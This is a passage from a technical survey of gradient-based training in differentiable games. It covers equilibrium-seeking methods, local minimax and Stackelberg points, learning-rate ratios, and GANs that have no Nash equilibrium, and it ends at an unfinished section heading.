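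Symplectic gradient adjustment, proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues, uses only the antisymmetric part K of v′, multiplying v by I + τK with τ > 0. On xy it has the same effect as consensus optimisation with γ = τ. At the origin of −x² + y², K is zero because the players do not interact, so training still moves away from it. But the origin of x² + 2xy + y²/2 remains stable for every τ. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry show by counterexample that both this method and consensus optimisation can converge to points that are not equilibria.

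Foglia and colleagues extend a less compute-intensive form of this adjustment to any number of players. They estimate the cross-derivatives from the change in each player's gradient over the last step instead of computing them. They prove that if the initial estimates are close to the true derivatives, the method converges locally to an equilibrium where v′ is invertible and negative semi-definite. The convergence is linear, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. In their test, a three-player game with four variables, the method converged from random initial estimates, and did so faster than plain gradient descent. Its matrices are still as large as v′, so two networks with a million weights each would need about four trillion entries.

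### Methods that attract only to equilibria

Local symplectic surgery, by Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, removes the interaction near a stationary point altogether. Let δ be the displacement from the point, so that v is approximately v′δ. The method first solves v′u = v for u, which recovers δ. It then multiplies u by v′ᵀ and averages the result with v:

½(v + v′ᵀu) ≈ ½(v′ + v′ᵀ)δ.

At a stationary point, the derivative of the new field is therefore the symmetric part of v′. In a zero-sum game, this matrix has diagonal blocks −f_xx for x and f_yy for y, and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are real, so the method doesn't oscillate, and they are all negative exactly at a differential Nash equilibrium. For x² + 2xy + y²/2, the new derivative is [−2 0; 0 1], so y moves away from 0, its worst response to x = 0.

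Solving for u exactly would take a lot of computation for a large network, so the practical version updates u by gradient descent alongside the weights, with steps that become much larger than those for the weights. This only needs products of v′ with vectors, which take about as much computation as a few gradients. In a two-variable test, plain training converged to four points, three of which were equilibria. Surgery converged only to those three, although the practical version first circled the fourth point for a while.

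The guarantee covers only differential Nash equilibria. For f = xy − y², plain training converges to the equilibrium from any starting point, but surgery's field is (0, −2y), so x never moves because surgery has removed the interaction that pulled it in. This calculation sets to zero the small correction that the method uses to keep the equation for u solvable. The ideal solution of Nagarajan and Kolter's GAN has the same structure, with no curvature for the generator, so the guarantee does not apply there. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry also warn that their method may cycle far from any equilibrium, or diverge if the game has none.

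Gupta and colleagues adjust the field differently, so that in continuous time the adjusted field's derivative at a stationary point is half the inverse of the symmetric part of v′. Inverting a symmetric matrix preserves the signs of its eigenvalues, so the attracting points are again exactly the differential Nash equilibria. They also give a discrete version with a linear local rate of convergence, whereas neither surgery nor the earlier method of Adolphs and colleagues was given a rate. A faster variant takes steps that reduce |v|² while it is far from a stationary point and switches to the first method once its steps become short. Another variant handles convex constraints by projecting each step back into the allowed set. They assume that f_xx and f_yy are invertible at every stationary point, which excludes the Dirac-GAN and networks with rescaling symmetries.

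Other recent work restricts the payoff instead of changing the field. A function g satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0,

½|∇g|² ≥ μ(g − min g).

A function g satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition if its squared gradient norm is at least a fixed positive multiple of g minus its minimum. Its gradient is then zero only at a global minimum, even if g is not convex, as with g(t) = t² + 3 sin² t. If f satisfies the condition in x for every y, and −f satisfies it in y for every x, every stationary point is a global equilibrium, so training cannot settle at a point that is not one. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves that alternating gradient descent ascent converges to a saddle point under this two-player condition, and under a version that imposes it on one player only. The payoff x² + 2xy + y²/2 fails the two-player condition because it has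 no maximum in y.

Such restrictions can be necessary to guarantee stable convergence from every starting point. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (November 2026), Soleymani, Farina and colleagues construct a quadratic zero-sum game in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. The points where neither player can gain, to first order, by changing their own numbers form a closed loop of six line segments, plus one isolated point. No continuous update rule that leaves all these points fixed can make the whole set a stable attractor for all starting points.

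The proof is topological. A box has no holes, so the loop can shrink to a point inside it. If an update rule with the desired properties existed, applying it many times to every stage of the shrinking would leave the loop in place and bring all other points very close to it. The loop would then shrink to a point inside a thin tube around itself, which is impossible.

The theorem covers projected gradient descent ascent and its momentum and optimistic variants, but not methods that are random or discontinuous, or that aim for one selected point. The points on the loop satisfy only the first-order condition. A method that moves away from such points when they are not local Nash equilibria would violate the theorem's assumption, so the theorem does not rule out methods like surgery.

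### When the costs do not sum to zero

In general-sum games, training can also move away from a strict equilibrium. In the earlier game with costs u₁²/2 − 3u₁u₂ and u₂²/2 − u₁u₂, the origin is a strict global equilibrium, but v′ = [−1 3; 1 −1] has eigenvalues −1 ± √3, or about 0.73 and −2.73. Because the first is positive, displacements in its eigenvector direction (√3, 1) grow. With a step size of 0.1, a displacement of 0.001 in that direction exceeds 1 after 100 steps. Both players' costs fall as they move away from the origin.

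Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry prove that if the players' costs are smooth, the matrix v′ has norm at most L everywhere, and every learning rate is below 1/L, then the starting points from which training converges to a strict saddle of the dynamics have total volume zero. A strict saddle is an equilibrium where some eigenvalues of v′ have positive real part and the others negative. Training therefore avoids such an equilibrium with probability one, even if it starts at random within a tiny ball around it. They prove a similar result for noisy gradients, provided the noise has some spread in every direction.

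Another experiment used linear-quadratic games, in which two players steer a shared linear system and each tries to minimize its own quadratic cost. The experiment covered 1,000 random systems for each of many cost settings. The global equilibrium was a strict saddle in up to about a quarter of the games, depending on the setting.

A differential Nash equilibrium can't repel training in every direction. The trace of v′ is negative because it is minus the sum of the players' own curvatures, so at least one eigenvalue has negative real part. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry conclude that if v′ is invertible, the equilibrium is either stable or a strict saddle. But an invertible v′ can also have purely imaginary eigenvalues. Let three players choose u₁, u₂ and u₃, with costs u₁²/2 + 2u₁u₂, u₂²/2 + 2u₂u₃ and u₃²/2 + 2u₃u₁. The origin is a differential Nash equilibrium with invertible v′, but the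 eigenvalues are −3 and ±i√3.

If the players share one cost, v′ is symmetric, so a point is stable exactly when v′ is negative definite there. Every stable point is then a local Nash equilibrium, but the converse can fail. With the earlier shared cost w₁² + w₂² − 3w₁w₂, where each player controls one number, the origin is a local Nash equilibrium, but v′ has eigenvalues −5 and 1 there, so training moves away from it.

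*Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games* (Chao, 2026) extends the PL condition to any number of players with separate costs. Plain gradient descent can still fail to reach an equilibrium under this condition, and Chao proposes modified versions that do converge. The game with eigenvalues −1 ± √3 is an example of this failure, even though each player's cost is strongly convex in its own strategy.

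### Different learning rates

Players often train at different speeds. If their learning rates are the diagonal entries of a matrix Λ, the matrix that governs training is Λv′ instead of v′. *Metric-Based Equilibrium Selection in Noncooperative Differentiable Games* (Mahesh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows when this change, or more general rescalings of the update, can alter stability.

Unequal learning rates cannot make a differential Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game unstable under continuous-time gradient training. Let v′ be the Jacobian of the players' payoff gradients, and let Λ be the diagonal matrix of their learning rates. If Λv′w = λw for a nonzero vector w, then v′w = λΛ⁻¹w. Multiply both sides on the left by the conjugate transpose of w. The left side then has a negative real part, because the symmetric part of v′ is negative definite at such an equilibrium. The right side is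 λ times a positive number, so Re λ is negative. For example, the matrix [−2 −3; 30 −40], in which player y learns ten times as fast as player x, is not negative semi-definite, but its eigenvalues are about −4.5 and −37.5.

At other stable points, the learning rates can matter even in a zero-sum game. In x² + 2xy + y²/2, let y's learning rate be ρ times x's. The matrix becomes [−2 −2; 2ρ ρ], whose trace is ρ − 2. The false solution therefore becomes unstable once ρ exceeds 2, because x then adjusts too slowly relative to y to keep it stable.

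In general-sum games where two players each control one number, learning rates again cannot destabilise a stable differential Nash equilibrium. Positive rates keep the trace of Λv′ negative and its determinant positive, so both eigenvalues have negative real parts. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* established this result.

With more coordinates, the rates can decide the outcome. Suppose player 1 controls u₁ and u₂ and has cost

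u₁²/2 + 5u₂² + u₁w + 5u₂w,

while player 2 controls w and has cost w²/2 − u₁w + 3u₂w. The origin is a strict global equilibrium. With equal learning rates it is stable, and the largest real part of an eigenvalue is about −0.29. If player 2 learns four times as fast, two eigenvalues have real part of about +0.11, and training spirals away. Mahesh and colleagues show that player-by-player rescaling can never make a differential Nash equilibrium repel in every direction, only turn it into a saddle.

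Rescaling the gradients can steer training toward one known equilibrium rather than another. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can safely hunt hares alone. Plain training reached the stag equilibrium from 36 of 81 starts and the hare equilibrium from the other 45. A rescaling that varies with the players' strategies kept both equilibria in place but made the hare equilibrium unstable, and all 81 runs reached the stag equilibrium. Because each hunter chooses a single number, rescaling each player's gradient separately could not have done this. The update has to mix their gradients, and its designer has to know both equilibria in advance.

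## When one player moves first

In adversarial training, the attacker sees the classifier before choosing a perturbation. In the standard GAN formulation, the discriminator responds to a fixed generator. Jin and colleagues argue that a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, is therefore the wrong solution concept for both problems.

The order of play can change the value of a game. Suppose x and y are numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff is (x − y)², which player x wants to minimize and player y wants to maximize. If x moves first, its best choice is ½, because y will reply with whichever end is farther away, and the payoff is ¼. If y moves first, x copies it and the payoff is 0. The order makes no difference for convex-concave payoffs on closed, bounded and convex strategy sets, but (x − y)² is convex in y rather than concave.

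Let φ(x) be the highest payoff y can reach once x is fixed. A global minimax point is a pair (x*, y*) in which x* minimises φ and y* is a best reply to x*. Game theorists call it a Stackelberg equilibrium, with x as the leader and y as the follower. One always exists if the payoff is continuous and the strategy sets are closed and bounded. Finding one is NP-hard in general, so Jin and colleagues define a local counterpart.

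### The response radius

A pair (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a number δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every positive δ up to δ₀

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max f(x, y′) over all y′ within h(δ) of y*

whenever x is within δ of x* and y is within δ of y*. The left inequality is the same as for a local Nash equilibrium. On the right, y may reply to x's move before anyone compares payoffs, so a deviation by x counts as a gain only if it survives the reply.

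The response radius h(δ) limits how far y may move in response when x moves by up to δ. It can be much larger than δ, but it must shrink to zero with δ, so only the payoff arbitrarily close to the point matters. At a local Nash equilibrium, h(δ) = 0 is enough, because x cannot gain from a small move even if y does not respond. Every local Nash equilibrium is therefore a local minimax point.

The converse fails in an example from *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023). A classifier with one parameter x has loss x − x³ on one category of data and −x³ on another, and its designer wants to minimize the larger loss. The usual reformulation adds a second player who puts weight y on the first category and 1 − y on the second, which gives the payoff f = −x³ + xy with y between 0 and 1. Near x = 0, the larger loss is x − x³ for x > 0 and −x³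 for x < 0. Both are positive, and the larger loss is 0 at x = 0, so x = 0 is a local solution of the designer's problem. But (0, 0) is not a local Nash equilibrium, because with y held at 0 the payoff is −x³, which the designer can lower by increasing x. The second player would respond by shifting weight to the first category, and a response radius of h(δ) = δ is enough to cancel the designer's gain.

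### The second-order conditions

Suppose v is zero at a point and f_yy is negative definite there. If x moves by a small vector a and y replies with b, the payoff changes by about

½aᵀf_xx a + aᵀf_xy b + ½bᵀf_yy b.

The best reply makes the slope in b zero, so f_yx a + f_yy b = 0 and b = −f_yy⁻¹f_yx a. Putting this back gives a change of ½aᵀSa, where

S = f_xx − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx.

S is the Schur complement of f_yy in the Hessian of f. It measures the curvature of f as x varies and y stays at its best response to x.

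Jin and colleagues prove that at a local minimax point, both gradients are zero and f_yy is negative semi-definite. If f_yy is negative definite at that point, S is positive semi-definite. Conversely, a stationary point where f_yy is negative definite and S is positive definite is a local minimax point, which they call strict. Their proof of the converse omits the minus sign from y's reply, but the argument works once the sign is restored.

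Take f = −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin. With y fixed at 0 the payoff is −x², so x gains by moving either way and the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. But f_xx and f_yy are both −2 and f_xy is 5, so

S = −2 − 5·(−½)·5 = 10.5.

The best reply to x is y = 2.5x, which raises the payoff to 5.25x². Any reply between about 0.21x and 4.79x keeps the payoff from falling below zero.

The interaction between the players cancels out of wᵀv′w, but here it can only help a point qualify. When f_yy is negative definite, the term −f_xy f_yy⁻¹ f_yx is positive semi-definite, so S is at least as large as f_xx. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that the generator has no curvature of its own at the ideal solution of a GAN, so that solution is not a differential Nash equilibrium. Such a point can still be a strict local minimax point, as the origin is in the model f = xy − y², where S = 0 + ½. Fiez and Ratliff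 (2020) prove in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* that, under common assumptions, the ideal solution of a GAN with a gradient penalty is also a strict local minimax point.

Symmetries in the networks can still prevent a stationary point from being a strict local minimax point. Let u be the direction in which rescaling a ReLU unit moves player x's weights. At a stationary point, f_xx u and f_yx u are both zero, so Su is zero too. A symmetry in y's network makes f_yy singular, which leaves S undefined. Strict local minimax points are therefore as rare as differential Nash equilibria among ReLU networks.

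### Letting y learn faster

Let ρ be the ratio of y's learning rate to x's. For −x² + 5xy − y², the matrix that governs training is [2 −5; 5ρ −2ρ], with trace 2 − 2ρ and determinant 21ρ. With equal rates (ρ = 1), the eigenvalues are ±4.58i and training spirals slowly outwards. When ρ exceeds 1, both eigenvalues have negative real part, and training converges to the origin if the steps are small enough.

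When each player controls one number and f_xx is negative, a strict local minimax point is stable exactly when ρ, the ratio of y's learning rate to x's, is greater than f_xx/f_yy. The larger |f_xx| is relative to |f_yy|, the faster y has to learn relative to x. No single value of ρ works for every game. For example, the payoff −x² + 2√ε xy − εy²/2 has a strict local minimax point at the origin for every ε > 0, but its threshold is 2/ε, which grows without bound as ε approaches 0.

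A larger ratio also removes false solutions, such as the origin of x² + 2xy + y²/2. That point does solve the game in which y moves first, since f_xx is positive and f_yy − f_yx f_xx⁻¹ f_xy = −1 is negative. Some stable points solve neither game. Jin and colleagues add a second pair of variables to get

x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2 − x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂².

The origin is stable for every ρ between ½ and 2, even though it is the worst choice for y in the first pair and for x in the second.

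Jin and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small steps, the points that are stable as ρ → ∞ are the strict local minimax points and possibly some stationary points with singular f_yy. This is because y moves so fast that x effectively always faces y's best reply, and so descends a function with curvature S. The eigenvalues split into a slow group near those of −S and a fast group near ρ times those of f_yy. In the example with S = 10.5, the eigenvalues at ρ = 100 are −11.2 and −186.8, compared with the predicted −10.5 and −200. Fiez and Ratliff point out that an equivalent result had long been known in the study of physical systems with fast and slow parts.

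They also show that the ratio ρ can stay finite. If S and f_yy are invertible at a stationary point, the point is stable for all ρ above some finite ρ* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Any other stable point becomes unstable above some finite ratio.

The proof finds ρ* using the fact that a point can change stability only when an eigenvalue crosses the imaginary axis, where the eigenvalue and its complex conjugate add up to zero. It constructs a polynomial in ρ that vanishes whenever this happens, and ρ* is the polynomial's largest positive root, or zero if it has none. Computing ρ* amounts to finding an eigenvalue of a matrix with one row for each pair of coordinates, one from each player. For two networks with a million weights each, that is a trillion rows, and the calculation also requires knowing the solution in advance. So in practice the theorem guarantees that a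 suitable ratio exists but doesn't provide its value.

Choosing a very large ratio ρ slows convergence, because the fast eigenvalues force x to take tiny steps. For −x² + 5xy − y² at ρ = 23, the eigenvalues are −21 and −23, and with the best step size the distance to the origin eventually shrinks by a factor of about 22 per step. At ρ = 100, even the best step size eventually shrinks it by only about 11% per step.

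For f = xy, gradient descent ascent moves away from the origin for every pair of constant learning rates, equal or unequal. The origin is a local Nash equilibrium, and therefore a local minimax point, but f_yy is zero there, so the theorems do not apply.

### Leaders and followers with separate costs

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, developed a closely related notion at about the same time, and theirs extends to general-sum games. Let the leader x have cost c₁ and the follower y have cost c₂. If y's reply keeps ∇y c₂ at zero, the leader's total slope is

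∇x c₁ − (c₂)_xy (c₂)_yy⁻¹ ∇y c₁,

which includes the effect of the reply. A differential Stackelberg equilibrium is a point where this slope is zero and the leader's total second derivative is positive definite. The 2019 definition does not explicitly require the follower to be at an optimum, so it literally admits the origin of x² + y², where the maximising player is at its worst. Fiez and Ratliff's later version for zero-sum games adds the missing condition and then agrees with the strict local minimax point.

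In a zero-sum game, ∇y c₁ is zero whenever the follower is at an optimum, so the extra term vanishes and the leader's stationary points are ordinary zeros of v. In other games the two can differ. Suppose two firms sell the same good at a price of 100 minus their total output, with unit costs of 5 and 2. If they choose output simultaneously, they produce about 30.7 and 33.7 units and earn 940 and 1,133. If the first firm commits first, it produces 46 units, the second replies with 26, and they earn 1,058 and 676. At (46, 26) the first firm would earn more by cutting its output while the second firm's stayed at 26, so v is not zero there, and no test based on v and v′ would find the point. The difference matters for the version of the GAN game usually used in practice, which is not zero-sum.

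Fiez and colleagues also train the leader with the total slope. In a zero-sum game, x then steps down ∇x f − f_xy f_yy⁻¹ ∇y f while y steps up ∇y f. The derivative of this rule at a stationary point is block triangular, with the eigenvalues of −S and f_yy. These eigenvalues are real, so the method does not rotate near the point, and they are all negative exactly when the point is a strict local minimax point. For −x² + 5xy − y², they are −10.5 and −2 with equal learning rates. At every step, x has to solve a linear system in f_yy, at least approximately.

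### Where the notion falls short

Local minimax points need not exist either. Jin and colleagues give the payoff y² − 2xy, with x and y both between −1 and 1. The payoff is convex in y, so its local maxima in y are at the ends. At y = 1 the payoff is 1 − 2x, so the minimizing player gains by increasing x. The maximizing player can't offset this with a small change in y, because y = 1 remains the best nearby choice until x reaches 1. At x = 1, y = 1 becomes the worst choice and y = −1 the best. The minimizing player then gains by decreasing x, until y = −1 becomes the worst choice at x = −1. No pair is therefore a local minimax point.

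This game has global minimax points at x = 0 with y = 1 or y = −1, but neither is stationary because the slope in x is −2 or 2. The same can happen when y's best replies are in the interior of its range. For f = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π, x does best at 0, where π and −π are equally good replies. y prefers the reply near π if x moves right and the one near −π if x moves left, so φ has a kink at 0. At (0, π) the slope in x is about 0.63, and x would gain by moving left if y could only adjust locally.

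A minimum of φ can therefore be a point where two distant replies tie, and no condition on derivatives at a single pair (x, y) will identify it. This could happen in adversarial training, where Mądry and colleagues found many separate perturbations of one image with nearly equal losses. Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point is also a local one if all of y's local maxima are global and the payoff is strongly concave in y around them. These conditions rule out jumps between distant replies.

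In 1974, Yuri Evtushenko proposed a local notion under which a point qualifies if it is a global minimax point within some neighbourhood of itself. Jin and colleagues object that this is not a local property. In the cosine example, (0, −π) qualifies if y can range from −2π to 2π, but not if y must stay between −2π and 0, because x would gain by moving right if y could not reply at π. Every local minimax point satisfies Evtushenko's definition, but a point that satisfies his need not be stationary.

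If a designer can solve y's problem almost exactly for each x, the local notion is unnecessary, because player x can descend φ directly by taking gradient steps against y's near-best reply. Jin and colleagues show that this leads to nearly stationary points of φ, with an error that depends on how close the replies are to the best one. Otherwise, looking for local minimax points instead of local Nash equilibria does not make the search easy. Both satisfy the same first-order conditions, and *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) shows that even points that satisfy them approximately can take exponentially many queries to find.

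### Calm points and a method that finds them

The conditions on S do not apply when f_yy is singular, and the response radius is then harder to control. For f = −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ = −(x − y³)², player y can restore the payoff to 0 by playing y = x^(1/3). The origin is therefore a local minimax point, with h(δ) = δ^(1/3). If x moves by 0.001, y has to move by 0.1, a hundred times as far, to restore the payoff.

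Ma and colleagues call a local minimax point calm if h(δ) = κδ works for some constant κ. Both players' moves are then of the same order, so second derivatives give a necessary condition even when f_yy is singular. For every move a by x there must be a reply b with

aᵀf_xx a + 2aᵀf_xy b + bᵀf_yy b ≥ 0.

In the example above, the left side is −2a² for every b, so the origin is not calm. For −x² + 2xy, the reply b = a/2 makes the left side 0, so the origin is calm even though f_yy is zero. Strict local minimax points are always calm, because y's best reply is nearly proportional to x's move.

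Second derivatives don't always determine whether a point is a local minimax point. The payoffs xy and xy + y³ have the same gradient and Hessian at the origin, but in the second game the maximizing player gains by increasing y from 0. Earlier methods for singular f_yy could guarantee only that the points they converge to pass second-order tests. In 2023 Chae and colleagues asked whether any method that uses only payoffs and gradients converges only to local minimax points.

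*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives a partial answer. Its method takes gradient steps with y learning faster than x, and damps the rotation with a variable that trails behind y and pulls y towards itself. It then compares the payoff at y's proposed position with the payoff at a random point nearby, holding x fixed. Player y jumps to the random point only if the gain exceeds a margin. The margin shrinks to zero as the gradient does, so the method eventually detects a persistent gain like the one from y³. If a run fails, the method restarts with a smaller search radius, a weaker pull and a larger learning-rate ratio, at first nearby and later from points across the whole space.

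The method converges from nearby starts to every calm local minimax point where the Hessian of f is invertible. If every stationary point has an invertible Hessian and at least one calm local minimax point exists, the method converges to a calm local minimax point with probability one from any non-stationary start. The analysis assumes continuous and bounded second derivatives, but the kinks in ReLU networks violate this assumption. The rescaling symmetries of these networks also make the Hessian singular. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random point near y may very rarely reveal a gain that exists in only a few directions.

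### When simultaneous play is the right model

A strict local minimax point requires f_yy to be negative definite, and the corresponding solution with y moving first requires f_xx to be positive definite. A point meets the strict conditions for both orders exactly when it is a differential Nash equilibrium. The Nash condition therefore suits a designer who does not know which player will move first, or who wants a solution that is valid for either order. An intermediate notion, the proximal equilibrium, lets y reply but penalises it for moving far.

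The simultaneous notion is also right when neither player can observe the other before choosing, as when two firms set their output without seeing each other's plans, or when attackers prepare their perturbations without access to the defender's classifier. An attacker who can examine the deployed classifier moves second, and the defender then has reason to minimise φ.

GANs are a less clear-cut example of a sequential game than Jin and colleagues suggest. The formula has the generator move first, but in practice both networks train together, and a discriminator with a modest learning rate may never come close to its best reply. For the payoff −x² + 5xy − y², where x minimizes and moves first and y maximizes, the origin solves the sequential game, but training converges to it only when y learns faster than x.

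If the players can randomise, the order of play doesn't matter for continuous payoffs on closed and bounded sets. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that min-max and max-min are then equal, even without convexity. In the game (x − y)², player y can pick 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x's best reply is ½, for an average payoff of ¼. The payoff is the same when x moves first. Jin and colleagues show that the minimising player can approximate its optimal randomised strategy by choosing uniformly at random from a finite list of strategies. The list length that suffices grows in proportion to the number of y's coordinates and roughly with the inverse square of the allowed error. To use this method, a defender would have to train many classifiers and pick one at random for each input, whereas ordinary adversarial training produces only one.

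## Whether a local Nash equilibrium exists and how hard it is to find

The second-order conditions apply to a given point. A game may have no point that satisfies them, and even when such points exist, finding one can take an impractical amount of computation.

### Stationary points without an equilibrium

Jin and colleagues give an example of a game with no local Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses any real number, and the payoff is f = sin(x + y), which x minimizes and y maximizes. Both slopes equal cos(x + y), so the stationary points form the parallel lines x + y = π/2 + kπ, one for each whole number k. Both f_xx and f_yy equal −sin(x + y). On the lines with even k they are −1, so y is at its best nearby point but x is at its worst. On the lines with odd k they are +1, and y is at its worst. Every stationary point therefore fails the necessary second-order condition.

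Gradient descent ascent never converges in this game. The payoff has equal slopes in x and y, and the players move in opposite directions, so x + y stays constant. Starting from (0, 0) with steps of 0.1, x falls by 0.1 and y rises by 0.1 at every step, while the payoff stays at 0.

A convex-concave payoff on closed, bounded and convex strategy sets always has an equilibrium. The sine game violates both conditions, but bounding the strategies alone would not guarantee an equilibrium. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020, *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*) use the earlier payoff (x − y)², with both players in [0, 1], as a counterexample. The payoff curves upward in y, so y can only be at a local maximum at 0 or 1. If y = 0, x moves to 0, and then y gains by moving up. The same reasoning rules out y = 1, so the game doesn't have even a local equilibrium.

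The existence proof fails here because it needs each player's set of best replies to be convex. Concavity of the payoff in y would make the maximising player's set convex, but in this game that player's best replies to x = ½ are only 0 and 1.

### GANs without an equilibrium

If a generator can reproduce the data exactly, it forms an equilibrium with a constant discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, consider this case uninteresting because the generator would memorise the training samples, which common regularisation methods prevent. They instead study a generator that cannot match the data.

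Several kinds of GAN provably have no Nash equilibrium when the data are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ > 1 in every coordinate and the generator outputs Wz + u. Here z is standard normal noise and the matrix W may not lengthen any vector, so the generator's samples are always less spread out than the data. The result covers the original GAN if the discriminator is unrestricted and the noise has as many coordinates as the data.

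A one-dimensional Wasserstein GAN has the payoff E[D(s)] − E[D(wz + u)], where s is a real sample, wz + u is a generated one, D can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1 in size, and |w| ≤ 1. The generator comes closest to the data with w = 1 and u = 0. The best discriminator against it is D(s) = |s|, because real samples lie farther from 0 on average. But with this discriminator fixed, the generator can lower the payoff by shifting u slightly in either direction, which moves its samples farther from 0 on average, so this pair is not a local Nash equilibrium.

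The payoff is linear in D, so a discriminator that cannot gain by a small change cannot gain by any change. The best discriminator always has the form |s − c|, up to a constant, and the generator then maximises E|wz + u − c|. This expectation is convex in u and has no local maximum, so the game has no local Nash equilibrium. The paper's introduction includes the same claim about all the paper's examples, but the theorem explicitly rules out local equilibria only for a second-order Wasserstein GAN with a quadratic discriminator.

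An equilibrium can exist even when the generator does not match the data. If the data have σ < 1 and W cannot shorten any vector, the generator's samples are too spread out. The discriminator then gives higher scores to samples near the centre, which keeps u at 0, and both kinds of Wasserstein GAN have an equilibrium.

Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three GAN variants on two image datasets (handwritten digits and celebrity faces) for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. In all six cases the generator's objective fell rapidly from the start and its images lost all quality. At a local equilibrium, small changes to the generator could not have lowered its objective, so the results suggest that training had not reached one. They are weaker evidence on whether these games have equilibria, since training may have stopped at a point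 that was not stationary.

### Letting the discriminator adjust

Farnia and Ozdaglar propose the proximal equilibrium mentioned earlier, in which the discriminator pays for its reply. In the notation used here, (x*, y*) is a λ-proximal equilibrium if, for all x and y,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over y′ of [f(x, y′) − (λ/2)‖y′ − y*‖²].

At λ = 0 the reply is not penalised, and the condition describes a global minimax point. As λ grows, fewer points qualify, and in the limit only Nash equilibria remain. For the earlier payoff −x² + 5xy − y², the best penalised reply to x is y′ = 5x/(2 + λ), which gives a penalised payoff of −x² + 25x²/(4 + 2λ). This is nonnegative for every x as long as λ ≤ 10.5, so the origin is a proximal equilibrium up to that value.

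For GANs, they measure the distance between two discriminators by how much the discriminators' slopes differ on real data. They prove that in a second-order Wasserstein GAN, the generator closest to the data and its best discriminator form a proximal equilibrium if the set of best discriminators is convex. Their result for the ordinary Wasserstein GAN also requires the transport between the two distributions to move every point at least some fixed positive distance. Their Gaussian example violates this condition because points near 0 barely move.

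When they repeated the freezing experiment with the proximal objective at λ = 0.1, the objective and the images changed little. Training with this objective raised the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, in all four configurations on CIFAR-10. The smallest gain was from 4.16 to 4.56 and the largest from 2.52 to 4.23. The proximal runs used 20 discriminator steps per generator step, compared with five in the ordinary runs, so the extra discriminator training may account for part of the gain.

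### A correct generator at a non-equilibrium

Using a finite sample can remove the equilibrium even if the generator family contains the true distribution. Zhang (2022), in *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*, studies a generator that filters random noise to imitate a signal whose statistics do not change over time. The discriminator chooses which averages of squared measurements to compare, and the payoff is the squared difference between the real and generated averages, each computed from n samples.

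Suppose first that the discriminator picks a single direction in which to measure the signals. Two finite samples almost never have the same covariance, so the discriminator can find a direction in which they differ and make the payoff positive. But once the direction is fixed, the generator can match the average in that direction and bring the payoff to 0. So there is almost surely no Nash equilibrium, however large the sample.

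With as many measurements as the signal has time points, the discriminator can measure the strength of each frequency. A generator that matches all of these strengths makes the payoff and both gradients 0, and it converges to the true generator as n grows. The payoff is a sum of squares, so 0 is the worst possible value for the discriminator. Zhang shows that f_yy has a positive eigenvalue at this point, which rules out an equilibrium, and that this eigenvalue shrinks to 0 as n grows.

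In simulations with 10,000 samples, plain training stayed near this solution for 10,000 steps, but over a million steps the payoff slowly rose in most runs. In a close approximation to continuous-time training, the generator's error stayed constant in most runs, even where the discriminator drifted. Zhang also found a family of discriminators that restores the equilibrium. These discriminators' measurements do not depend on when a pattern occurs in the signal, so a generator that matches the strength of each frequency makes the payoff 0 for every discriminator in the family.

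### Approximate points always exist

Because exact local equilibria may not exist, complexity theorists study a weaker target. Given convex strategy sets X and Y, a pair (x, y) is an ε-approximate first-order point if

∇x f·(x′ − x) ≥ −ε and ∇y f·(y′ − y) ≤ ε

for every x′ in X and y′ in Y. With ε = 0 this is the earlier first-order condition for players who may be at the edge of their sets.

If the sets are also closed and bounded and the gradient is continuous, such a point exists even for ε = 0. Taking one step of gradient descent ascent and projecting the result back onto the strategy sets defines a continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex set to itself. By Brouwer's theorem this map has a fixed point, which satisfies both inequalities. For (x − y)² on the unit square, every point with x = y satisfies them, but none is a local Nash equilibrium.

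Daskalakis and colleagues define an approximate equilibrium, the (ε, δ)-local equilibrium, as a point where neither player can gain ε or more by an allowed move of length at most δ. Let G bound the size of the gradient and L the rate at which it changes. The problem behaves differently in three ranges of δ.

- If δ < ε/G, every point qualifies, because no move that short changes the payoff by ε.
- If δ < √(2ε/L), an equilibrium always exists. At an exact first-order point the slopes offer no gain, and curvature adds at most Lδ²/2, which is less than ε.
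- If δ is comparable to the size of the strategy sets, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard.

For (x − y)² on the unit square, L is 4, so with ε = 0.01 the middle range ends at a radius of about 0.07. At (½, ½), moving y that far increases its payoff by only 0.005, which is less than ε, so the point qualifies even though y is at its worst nearby choice. Conditions in the middle range therefore cannot rule out points with the wrong curvature. The earlier definition for players with a shared cost can rule them out because it uses a smaller ε for the same radius.

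Conversely, a player with slope g and room to move gains at least gδ − Lδ²/2 from a step of length δ. At an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium with δ close to √(2ε/L), that player's slope is therefore at most about √(2εL). So the two notions of approximation are nearly interchangeable in the middle range.

### What PPAD-hardness means

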